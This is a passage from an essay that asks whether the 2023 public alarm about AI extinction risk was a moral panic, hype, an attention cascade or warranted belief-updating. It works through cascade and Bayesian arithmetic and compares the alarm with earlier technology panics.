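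Critics of technology can spread hype too. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the promoters' claims about what a technology can do but calls the results terrible. If a company says its advertising software can make people buy anything, a critic who replies that the software will destroy free will is agreeing with the company about how well it works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to fears of an AI apocalypse.

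According to Bareis and colleagues, Vinsel sees this kind of criticism as an academic business model, because a frightening new technology gives scholars something to study and a reason to ask for funding. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 complaint that researchers who say they care about harm often choose fashionable technologies that few people yet use, and neglect the ones that are hurting people now. The historian David Brock uses the phrase "wishful worries" for problems it would be nice to have.

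Criti-hype is the only idea in this group that is mainly about alarm. It explains how a company and its fiercest critics can repeat the same exaggeration. But if AI systems become as capable as the companies say, critics who believed them will have been right about capabilities. The idea also doesn't explain why philosophers and computer scientists worried about extinction years before companies were selling chatbots.

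### Attention cycles and competition for attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article about American concern for the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, the problem exists and may already alarm some experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, dramatic events make the public both alarmed and confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost, including to those who benefit from the present arrangements. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart and others get bored, and a newer problem often takes its place. In the last, the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and laws created when interest was highest may continue to address it.

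Downs thought a problem was especially likely to go through this cycle if most people did not directly suffer from it, if its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention for long. Catastrophic AI risk met the first two conditions in 2023, because nobody had suffered an AI catastrophe and the technology that might cause one was useful to its customers and profitable for its developers. The third is more doubtful, because a new model or a strange conversation with a chatbot can make the subject exciting again.

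Downs's account explains alarm and optimism together, so it fits 2023 rather well. People who signed the pause letter were alarmed, but they also hoped that laboratories could use six months to agree on safety protocols. In Downs's model, people can turn away from a real danger simply because it is expensive to deal with. He believed that America's environmental problems were real, and he did not think that people lose interest because they discover a problem was imaginary.

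In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described social problems as competing for public attention, and doubted that they move through fixed stages. Newspapers have limited space, parliamentary committees have limited time, and people can worry about only so many things. The number of problems that get public attention depends on these limits, which they called "carrying capacities", and there are always more harmful conditions than there is room for. Campaigns do better if their problem is dramatic and new and fits what powerful groups already care about. Success in one place also helps elsewhere, since politicians read newspapers and journalists report on politicians.

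Extinction is about as dramatic as a problem can be, so this model gives a simple reason for its prominence in 2023. Campaigners who spoke of a small chance of everyone dying had an advantage over those who spoke of biased hiring software, even if the software was doing more harm at the time. The model also explains why Lazar and colleagues cared about the ranking of AI's dangers. When space is limited, a front page about extinction may displace one about present harms. But it may also displace a story unrelated to AI, or make editors more interested in AI stories of every kind. Only a count of what newspapers printed could show which happened.

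Newspapers can also enlarge a story by reacting to one another's coverage. The Dutch media researcher Peter Vasterman calls this a "media-hype". Powers quotes a definition of it as a "media-generated, wall-to-wall news wave" that begins with a single event and reinforces itself inside the news media. Once a subject is news, journalists look for similar incidents, link them to the original event, and publish background articles and opinions about it. Readers may then think that incidents are becoming more common when journalists are only reporting more of them. The story that a drone had killed its operator may have spread this way, because by June 2023 editors were already looking for stories about dangerous AI.

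Vasterman's model applies equally well to fear and enthusiasm, and researchers have used it to study coverage of violence and disease. He leaves exaggeration out of his definition of a news wave. In his view, an observer can identify one from the way it grows, without first showing that the concern was unwarranted. Powers replies that this still requires judgement, since somebody has to decide which articles are reporting events and which are making news. She is right, but identifying a news wave is still easier than deciding whether the concern was disproportionate. A researcher can trace whether an article followed a new incident or another newspaper's article without knowing how likely AI is to kill everyone.

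### How a cascade works

In Vasterman's model, journalists follow other journalists, sometimes for poor reasons. Sensible people can also follow one another for good reasons and all still be wrong. Economists call this an informational cascade. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a standard model of it in 1992, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar one the same year.

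Suppose AI either is or isn't seriously dangerous, and everyone starts by thinking the two equally likely. Each person looks into it privately and gets a hint that is right two times in three. They then say in turn whether they are worried. Everyone hears what the earlier people said, but not their hints. Anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced goes with their own hint.

Ana speaks first, and her hint points to danger. Such a hint is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, so her odds that AI is dangerous rise from even to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. She says she is worried. Ben's hint also points to danger. He can tell what Ana's was, so he doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and says he is worried too. If his hint had pointed to safety, his evidence would have been balanced and he would have said he wasn't worried, so the others can work out his hint as well.

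Carla's hint points to safety. This lowers the odds of danger from 4:1 to 2:1, which still makes danger 67 per cent likely. She says she is worried despite her own hint, which is right on the evidence she has. Since she would have said the same with the opposite hint, nobody learns anything from her answer. Dev, who answers next, has the same public evidence as Carla did, and so does everyone after him. Even after a hundred people have said they are worried, the public evidence is still only Ana's and Ben's hints. A listener who understands this will put the chance of danger at 80 per cent, but one who mistakes the answers for a hundred separate pieces of evidence will be almost certain of it.

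We can also calculate how often such a group goes wrong. Suppose AI is safe. The chance that Ana's and Ben's hints both wrongly point to danger is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and the chance that both correctly point to safety is 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, the evidence cancels out, and Carla and Dev start again from even odds. A pair who agree are four times as likely to be right as wrong, so a false alarm takes hold one time in five. A person relying on a single hint would be wrong more often, one time in three. But if 101 people pooled their hints and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The group loses nearly all of its knowledge because people share their conclusions but not their evidence.

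The same arithmetic can produce false calm. If Ana and Ben had both found signs of safety, everyone after them would have said they weren't worried, including people with private signs of danger. Some of the silence about AI risk before 2023 could have been a cascade too, so it would be wrong to assume that only the later alarm was one.

Cascades can also end suddenly, because they rest on so little evidence that one well-informed person can reverse them. Suppose a hundred people have said they are worried, and then an expert speaks whose hints, as everyone knows, are right nine times in ten. If her hint points to safety, the odds of danger drop from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 per cent, so she says she isn't worried. The next person will agree with her even if their own hint points to danger, since that only raises the odds to 8:9. Hinton could have had the opposite effect on people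 who were calm about AI mainly because others were. A rapid change of opinion after someone like him speaks may look like a panic, but it can also be a reasonable response to a well-informed view.

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory with signals that were right two times in three. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could, although some participants stuck with their own signals. Outside the laboratory, people can explain their reasons as well as announce their conclusions, which lets others see the evidence. Stating probabilities also helps, because Carla would put the probability of danger at 67 per cent after a hint of safety and 89 per cent after a hint of danger, so everyone could tell which hint she had received.

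The 31,000 signatures on the pause letter give much less information than 31,000 independent judgements would, because people who signed late could see how many others already had. Many of those late signatories may still have studied the question themselves, so anyone who wants to know how much evidence the signatures represent would have to find out how the signatories reached their views.

### Availability cascades and attention bubbles

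Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, which Fortune used to explain the alarm of 2026, adds two mechanisms to the informational one. Their 1999 article, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, starts from a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Each news story about a danger makes it easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, and people talk about it more. The second mechanism is reputational pressure. Some people say they are worried, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant. Campaigners who understand these mechanisms, whom the article calls "availability entrepreneurs", can set off a cascade deliberately.

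One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. In the late 1970s residents campaigned over the risk to their health, and the story became national news. The government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to pay for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They argue that the fear and the spending went well beyond what studies of the residents' health could support. But the chemicals were there, and an availability cascade can form around a real hazard and make it seem much worse than it is.

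This model explains alarm better than enthusiasm, since frightening stories are easy to remember and few people want to seem indifferent to a danger. It needs some adjustment for extinction, because there is no past example to recall. In 2023 people could instead recall films and chatbot conversations like the one Roose published in February. A chatbot that behaves strangely is only weak evidence that a later system could wipe out humanity, but it makes the idea much easier to picture.

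Reputational pressure also worked against expressing both worry and doubt. The Center for AI Safety published its statement partly to help people voice worries they already had. Later, a researcher whose colleagues had all signed might have found it awkward to express doubts. Kuran and Sunstein's theory allows for both. Finding out which was more common would require comparing people's public and anonymous statements.

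In terms of these models, attention is a bubble when most of it comes from feedback, meaning coverage that prompts more coverage, and it collapses when that feedback weakens. Suppose new products, research and accidents lead directly to 10 articles a week, and every 10 articles lead to 8 more because editors react to other newspapers. Those 8 lead to about 6 more, and so on, for a weekly total of 50. If editors get bored and every 10 articles lead to only 5 more, the total drops to 20, even though events still lead directly to 10. In general, the total is the number of articles that events produce directly, divided by one minus the feedback rate, which falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in this example.

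A bubble in this sense is about attention, while a cascade is about what people believe or say they believe. The two often occur together, as in an availability cascade, but they don't have to. A cascade can outlast the news coverage because the people in it have no reason to change their minds until new evidence arrives.

Showing that 2023 was an attention bubble would take careful work, because some of the coverage responded directly to events such as the release of GPT-4 and Hinton's departure from Google. The open letters are harder to classify. A letter signed by famous scientists is itself a newsworthy event, but some of the scientists may have signed because of earlier news coverage.

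## Warranted updating and the observations that would tell the readings apart

Waddington objected that nobody can call a reaction disproportionate without a standard of proportion. Probability theory supplies such a standard for beliefs, though not for headlines or laws. Readers can use it to check how far a piece of evidence should change someone's existing opinion about how dangerous AI is, but not to work out the danger from scratch.

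### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. In the odds form given in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, the prior odds (the odds someone gave a hypothesis before the evidence) times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds (the odds afterwards). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Updating is warranted when a person's odds change by about that factor.

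Suppose a researcher thinks in early 2022 that there is a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2045. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) That is odds of 1 to 4. She then tries a new chatbot and judges that such a system was twice as likely to exist by now if human-level AI is coming by 2045 as if it isn't. Her odds double:

1/4 × 2 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 33 per cent. If she also gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and sees no other way for AI to cause one, her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rises from 2 per cent to 3.3 per cent.

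The rule also lets us infer from a change in someone's confidence how strong they took the evidence to be. If a colleague went from 20 to 90 per cent after trying the same chatbot, his odds rose from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. That commits him to the view that the chatbot was 36 times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is not, and other people can ask him why.

Disagreements are usually about the likelihood ratio. Starting from 20 per cent, someone who thinks fluent language is much easier for a machine than reasoning might put the ratio at 1.1 and move to only 22 per cent. Someone who had expected language to be among the last abilities a machine would acquire might put it at 5 and move to 56 per cent. Both have followed the rule correctly, so although the rule can expose a belief that has moved absurdly far, it allows a wide range of reasonable responses to ChatGPT.

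If seeing the chatbot raises the researcher's estimate, not seeing it would have to lower it. Suppose she had thought such a chatbot 80 per cent likely to appear by the end of 2022 if human-level AI was coming by 2045, and 40 per cent likely if not. Had none appeared, she should have lowered her estimate to about 8 per cent. The two possible estimates, 33 and 8 per cent, average out at her original 20 per cent when weighted by how likely each outcome was. Someone who knows in advance that the next piece of news will make them more worried should therefore be more worried already.

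### When testimony counts as evidence

Most people cannot judge for themselves what a language model implies about the future, so they rely on experts. The rule for whether a chatbot is evidence also applies to expert testimony. A signature on a warning is evidence that the danger is real if the expert was more likely to sign in that case than if the danger were imaginary. If the expert would have signed either way, perhaps as a favour to a friend, the signature is not evidence.

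It is a mistake to treat the 350 or so early signatures on the extinction statement as independent evidence. If they were independent, and each was twice as likely if the danger was real, together they would multiply the odds of danger by 2 to the power of 350, a number with 106 digits. A reader who had started out thinking the danger a one in a billion possibility would then have to become practically certain of it, which is absurd.

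Experts in one field go to the same universities, read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to be wrong together. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) examines how much this costs. If *n* experts have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 350 signatories and a correlation of 0.2, the answer is about 4.9. Adding more signatories hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) arrives at the same ceiling for experts who state probabilities. Five independent signatures would multiply the odds by 32 in this example, which is still a lot of evidence.

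Nobody has measured the correlation among people who sign letters about AI. In other fields it is often high. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine whose forecasts of its yearly sales of advertising pages had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, that makes the thirteen equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. The other studies it cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this agreement is harmless, since good forecasters who follow the same facts will agree because they are right.

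The formula measures the precision of an average, and a majority vote can sometimes do better. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group whose members sometimes all copy one opinion and otherwise judge independently. If they copy a fifth of the time and each member is right two times in three, the pairwise correlation is again 0.2, but a majority of 350 would be right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for five independent people. So a reader needs to know both how the signatories influence one another's opinions and how strongly those opinions are correlated.

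In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett argues that an extra opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already had. He imagines a chicken whose sex is in doubt. Dawn judges by its head movements that it is female, while millions of other people judge by its strut that it is male. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies one. The millions will therefore always agree with each other, so they count as one opinion against Dawn's, and an onlooker should be undecided.

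The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who rely on others often do some checking of their own. If a student copies an answer in a logic exam after testing a few steps, his agreement adds some evidence that the answer is right. Barnett can accept this, because a student who checks might have found a mistake, so nobody could have been sure that he would agree. Similarly, if a professor signed the extinction statement because Hinton had, her signature adds evidence to the extent that she would have refused if his reasons had looked bad to her.

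In Barnett's view, the most surprising signatures are the strongest evidence. A convert is more informative than a campaigner who had already warned about AI for twenty years before signing in 2023. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice a murderous AI and switch the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that by 2023 he was warning of an existential risk. He was worried about malicious people, however, rather than a superintelligent machine.

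A list of signatures also leaves out everybody who declined. A list of 350 experts is impressive if the organisers approached 400, but if they approached 10,000, most of the evidence points the other way. Surveying a whole field with the same question avoids this problem if enough people answer.

### Sudden alarm and quiet years

People often point to the speed of the 2023 surge as a sign of panic. A belief can change slightly, however, while behaviour changes completely. Doctors meet this when they have to decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) set out the reasoning, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula. Treatment makes sense when the probability of disease is above

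1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 25 per cent. A doctor who thinks the disease 20 per cent likely should hold off, and one who thinks it 33 per cent likely should treat.

Suppose a hundred AI researchers put the chance of serious danger at anything from 15 to 24 per cent, and each would speak out publicly at 25, so none has yet done so. Then a new model doubles everyone's odds. The least worried researcher moves from 15 to 26 per cent, so all hundred speak out. A journalist counting public warnings would see them jump from none to a hundred in a month, although nobody's estimated probability had doubled.

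Governments tend to move in bursts too. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) explain policy change by how political systems allocate attention and process information out of proportion to its importance. An official with forty problems may ignore one for years and then deal with it in a week. A panic would also produce a sudden rise in attention, so suddenness does little to distinguish panic from warranted updating.

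Under the same formula, a frightening outcome is not enough to justify action, because *B* measures how much the treatment helps rather than how severe the disease is. If a six-month pause would not make AI any safer, its benefit is zero, and no probability of extinction would justify it.

The absence of a catastrophe so far, another popular test, barely helps to distinguish a small risk from none. Suppose AI carries a constant 5 per cent risk of catastrophe per century. The chance of getting through any three years safely is then 0.95 to the power of 0.03, or about 99.85 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there is no risk. The likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that someone evenly split between the two views should lower their belief in the 5 per cent risk only from 50 per cent to 49.96 per cent after three safe years.

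Quiet years count more strongly against bolder claims. If a campaigner had said in 2023 that there was an even chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of three quiet years would have been only one in eight. Most people who worry about extinction expect little danger until much more capable systems exist, so quiet early years are even weaker evidence against their view than against a prediction of constant risk. That expectation also makes their view hard to refute, so critics are entitled to ask what would change the believers' minds sooner.

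Surgeons face a similar problem when they report that an operation has never killed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend taking about 3/*n* as the highest plausible risk when something has not happened in *n* cases and *n* is more than 30. After 300 operations without a death, the risk could still be 1 per cent. Three years are far too few for the rule. Ruling out a constant risk of 5 per cent per century this way would take nearly 6,000 years without the event.

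With so little to count, an estimate has to rest on other information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting everything one knows into the prior, and warns that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. For AI, the other information includes experiments on how models behave, the speed of technical progress and the history of earlier technologies. People who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about how to weigh this information.

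### The distinguishing observations

Evidence supports one hypothesis by undermining its competitors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. An observation therefore supports the moral panic reading only if it fits the other readings less well. The table below lists nine observations that could distinguish the four readings.

| Observation | Moral panic | Hype cycle | Attention bubble or cascade | Warranted updating | How strongly it separates them |
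|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | Press or campaigners | Companies and investors | A few visible people, then imitators | Specialists, before the coverage | Moderately |
| Whether beliefs move in both directions with evidence | Up easily, down rarely | Up and down with the products' success | They follow other people's opinions | Yes | Strongly |
| Whether concern outlasts coverage | No | Not if products disappoint | Attention fades, but a cascade of belief may last | Yes, unless reassuring evidence arrives | Moderately |
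| Whether a folk devil appears | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Moderately if absent, weakly if present |
| Whether consensus forms | Yes, quickly | Yes, about the technology's power | Yes, quickly and with few reasons | Slowly, or not at all | Weakly |
| How specific the claims are | Vague and elastic | Grand about power, vague about dates | Phrases repeated without the detail | Mechanisms, conditions and probabilities | Moderately |
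| Whether believers bear costs | Mostly the folk devil pays | Believers profit | Agreeing is cheap | Some pay, in line with their beliefs | Moderately against hype, otherwise weakly |
| Whether institutions persist | Often | Until the money runs out | Often, if founded at the peak | Yes, with changing tasks | Weakly |
| How dated predictions fare | Badly, with little revision | Capabilities arrive late or never | No better than guesses | As well as their stated probabilities imply | Strongly for capabilities, weakly for extinction |

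In the last column, "weakly" means a likelihood ratio below about 2 between the readings that differ most, "moderately" means 2 to 5, and "strongly" means more than 5. The ratios are rough judgements, since nobody has a large enough sample of past alarms to calculate them.

The nine results are not all independent, so simply multiplying them together would be a mistake. For example, a society that has found a folk devil will probably also reach a consensus quickly, so those two observations overlap, much as the signatures do. Researchers, newspapers and the public also each need a separate set of answers.

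### Timing and changes of belief

If specialists became worried before news coverage rose, the coverage did not create their worry. Dated news counts can show when coverage rose. Surveys of researchers from before November 2022 are much better evidence of when experts changed their minds than the open letters, which cannot establish that timing. On the hype reading, the many specialists employed by AI companies may have a commercial motive for expressing concern, so it helps to look separately at academics with no such interest.

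Whether people worry less after good news is a strong test of which reading is right, because panicking people find ways to treat all news as bad. They would worry more if a new model turned out to be dangerous, and if it turned out to be safe, they would say it was hiding something. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has to find a safe result reassuring if a dangerous one would have alarmed them. To test this, researchers need to survey the same people repeatedly, because an average can stay the same while individuals change their views in opposite directions, or it can change only because different people answered.

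*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test of rational updating that does not require judging how strong the evidence was. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's probability, so uncertainty is greatest at 50 per cent. It measures movement by squaring each change in *p* and adding up the squares. If someone updates rationally, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. A forecaster who goes from 20 per cent to 60 and back again has moved a good deal but is no more certain than at the start. This can happen once by bad luck, but someone who does it repeatedly is overreacting.

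Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 political events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20 per cent more than they should have. Some overreaction is therefore normal even among people trying to be accurate, so a little of it among AI forecasters would not show that they had panicked.

The test suits predictions about AI's abilities much better than predictions about extinction. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching that total would take about 170 changes from 20 to 33 per cent, which contribute about 0.018 each, or 7,500 changes from 2 to 4 per cent, which contribute 0.0004 each.

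Surveys can show whether public concern outlasts media coverage, but only if pollsters ask the same question again after coverage falls. If coverage fell by two thirds and concern stayed level, that would be evidence against the simplest version of the panic reading, though a cascade of belief would still be possible. A fall in concern would be harder to interpret, since people also get used to real dangers.

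### What people say about the danger

Discourse analysis, the study of how people write and talk, can show whether the warnings had a folk devil, a person or group cast as the villain. A folk devil is one of the five criteria for a moral panic, and its absence is more informative than its presence. Suppose that eight in ten moral panics have one, and so do five in ten well-founded alarms, because people also blame those who cause real dangers. Finding a folk devil would then favour a panic by a ratio of 1.6, while finding none would favour a well-founded alarm by 2.5. The researcher has to decide in advance who would count, because someone looking for a villain can find one in almost any coverage.

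Consensus is poor evidence for any one reading, because a panic, a cascade and overwhelming evidence would all produce it. Disagreement is just as ambiguous. If two experts start at 1 per cent and 50 per cent and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, they should move to 2 per cent and 67 per cent. Both have then updated correctly, but they are still far apart. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, differ so much about the risk that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Knowing that these camps exist is less useful than knowing how large they are and whether their views are getting closer, which surveys of a whole field can show.

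Specific claims are easier to check, so people who have examined the evidence should be more willing to make them. A specific warning might describe how an AI system would get hold of a pathogen, what abilities it would need and how likely this is by a certain date. A panicking writer has less reason to go into detail. But Swoboda and colleagues found loose language on both sides of the AI debate. Bengio, who is worried about extinction, has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably, and Aidan Gomez, who thinks the focus on such risks is a mistake, has mixed up "existential threats" with "long-term risks".

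Specific details can also mislead, as the inflated American figures for missing children did. Discourse analysts therefore need to check where a figure came from and whether the person using it would give it up if it proved wrong.

### Costs, institutions and predictions

The main evidence here is what companies and researchers did, because people who give something up to act on a belief probably mean what they say. Hinton gave up a job at Google. A company that delayed a profitable product because of a safety test would also be giving something up, whereas one that warned of extinction while speeding up its releases would look more like a promoter. How much a sincere person would give up depends on the belief, though. An executive who puts the risk at 4 per cent, and expects rivals to carry on regardless, could sincerely believe this and still decide not to close the company.

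Looking at what people sacrifice for their beliefs about AI risk helps distinguish hype from the other readings much better than it helps distinguish panic from warranted concern. A sacrifice suggests that a belief is sincere, but a sincere belief can still be unfounded, as when someone sells a house because a preacher has announced the date of the end of the world.

Critics who suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch often mention that investment in AI rose as the warnings spread. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern. They are right that the timing alone cannot settle the question, because investment and warnings would have risen together under either account. Internal company documents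 or investors' own reasons for investing would be more informative.

An institution's existence is poor evidence that the concern behind it was warranted, because institutions can outlive the mood that created them, as the American centre for missing children did. Its behaviour is more informative. A government institute set up to test AI models is responding to evidence if it drops tests that turned out to be pointless and adds others as new dangers appear. One that publishes the same warning every year may just be protecting its budget.

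Dated predictions are the best evidence, provided that the forecasters stated probabilities and there are many cases. If someone gives a 20 per cent chance to each of ten unrelated events, about two should happen. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, there is about an 11 per cent chance that none of the events will happen, so a short list of failed predictions proves very little. Comparing collections of expert forecasts with what AI systems have since become able to do can provide enough cases.

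A good record of forecasting AI's abilities would support only half of the case for worrying. The researcher who raised her estimate of the chance of human-level AI from 20 to 33 per cent also assumed a one in ten chance that it would end in catastrophe. If such a system arrived in 2035, she would have been right to raise the first figure, and her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 3.3 to 10 per cent, but her one in ten assumption would still be untested.

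## The comparison with earlier technology alarms

Critics of the 2023 surge often argued that earlier panics about novels, recorded music, electricity and overpopulation had come to nothing, so fears about AI probably would too. In Bayesian terms, they were using the record of past alarms as a prior. That is a sensible way to start when direct evidence is scarce, but the answer depends heavily on which alarms a writer includes.

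### The tech panic cycle

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), the most detailed version of the argument, came out on 1 May 2023, four weeks before the extinction statement. It describes a four-stage cycle. At first, few people know about a new technology and few fear it. Then campaigners, threatened industries and journalists spread alarm, and politicians repeat it. Next, the fears fade as people use the technology and come to like it. Finally, people laugh at the old worries, and campaigners move on to something newer. The cycle resembles Orben's, but Grady and Castro mostly blame the campaigners, while Orben mostly blamed slow science.

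Printed books, recorded sound and film all provoked alarm. In 1897 an American newspaper blamed a 16-year-old girl's suicide on sentimental novels. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. In 1916 the British Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, said that films were making children delinquent. In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

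Grady and Castro chose these cases because books, records and films resemble generative AI in having many uses, offering new kinds of content and making content much cheaper. They also found plenty of exaggeration in 2023. Vice, for example, claimed in a headline that AI would affect the jobs of 80 per cent of American workers, when the researchers had written that about 80 per cent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Grady and Castro concluded that governments should put off any new law aimed at generative AI until the last stage of the cycle.

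The comparison works well for worries about content, such as those about student essays, artists' incomes and fake news, but badly for worries about extinction. Nobody feared that a novel would act on its own, and none of the three similarities bears on whether people could lose control of a machine.

Even the historical cases do not fully fit the cycle. Talking pictures put thousands of American cinema musicians out of work within a few years, though Grady and Castro call musicians' fears for their jobs unfounded because records did not replace live shows. In 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making records, and it ended the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro accept that some past risks were real and that people often adapted to reduce them. The royalties were one such adaptation, and musicians got them by protesting.

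A bigger problem with their advice to wait is that the cycle has no stage for an alarm that turns out to be correct. A government that followed the advice would wait for the public to start laughing at the alarm before it acted. People would not start laughing at a real danger, so the government would never act on one.

### Longer lists of false alarms

Marc Andreessen made a broader claim with less evidence. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, he wrote that every technology that matters had set off a moral panic, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet". He also argued that AI is computer code with no goals of its own, and no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He wanted governments to enforce existing criminal laws, use AI to defend against people who misuse it, and spread it through the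 economy as fast as possible so that the United States stays ahead of China. He wrote with Washington in mind because, as he explains in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023), a "hysterical freakout" had arrived there.

If Andreessen is right that every important technology causes a panic, then a panic is not evidence about whether a technology is safe, because dangerous and harmless technologies would both cause one. He partly concedes this when he writes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern. Cars are a poor example for his argument. They did not destroy society, but they kill more than a million people a year, and they would kill more if people had not worried enough to demand seat belts and driving tests.

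Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, are more careful, accepting that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue calmly. They object to rhetoric that frightens politicians into extreme measures. Signs of it, they write, include talk of godlike machines, references to *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of the downsides. They want policymakers to deal with actual harms rather than hypothetical ones.

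One of their precedents is the fear of electricity in the late nineteenth century. They write that society would have suffered if policymakers had acted on this fear and restricted electric power. But New York's policymakers did act after a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of overhead wires in October 1889, above a busy Manhattan street and in front of a large crowd. The city cut down dangerous wires and made companies put them underground, and New Yorkers still got electric light.

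The philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life might end by 2000 unless a single world government held all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues conclude that if people can manage nuclear weapons, they can manage AI, which is not a weapon. Russell was certainly too confident. But governments did respond to the danger by signing treaties that limited nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb, and a few close calls, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, suggest that luck helped too.

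James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the boldest list of earlier alarms in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, except for the fear of nuclear war. He thinks that fear taught people to expect catastrophe from science. His examples include a 1964 prediction of an age of famine, the belief in the early 1970s that the Earth could not support 4 billion people, and peak oil. He warns that rules based on exaggerated fears would hold back economies and hurt poorer people most. He thinks the real problems are helping workers change jobs and sharing out the new wealth.

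Some of these predictions did fail badly; the population has doubled since the early 1970s. Others are odd choices, such as a pundit's warning in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure counts only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Even if the pundit's figure was too high, the warning came a few months before a terrible pandemic began, so it does not belong on a list of false alarms.

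Famine is a harder case. The mass starvation that people predicted did not happen, partly because plant breeders developed much higher-yielding wheat and rice. Some of the governments and foundations that paid for this work did so because they feared famine.

### The money on both sides

Weiss-Blatt's review of 2023 for Techdirt relies more on funding than on precedents. She reports that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's funds, and that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, supplied more than 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's. She objects to growing pressure on governments to monitor and criminalise AI development, and predicts a backlash in 2024.

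Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* separates two motives for spreading panic. It says companies such as OpenAI engage in "panic marketing", the motive that Luccioni and LaCroix also suspect, while campaigners make panic itself their business. It cites as a precedent the alarm about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy accused of swinging elections with Facebook data. The accusation made Facebook's advertising sound irresistible, which did not hurt sales.

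Andreessen makes a similar distinction using Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, while bootleggers wanted a ban because they could then sell it illegally. He says anyone who draws a salary or a grant to spread fear of AI is probably a bootlegger.

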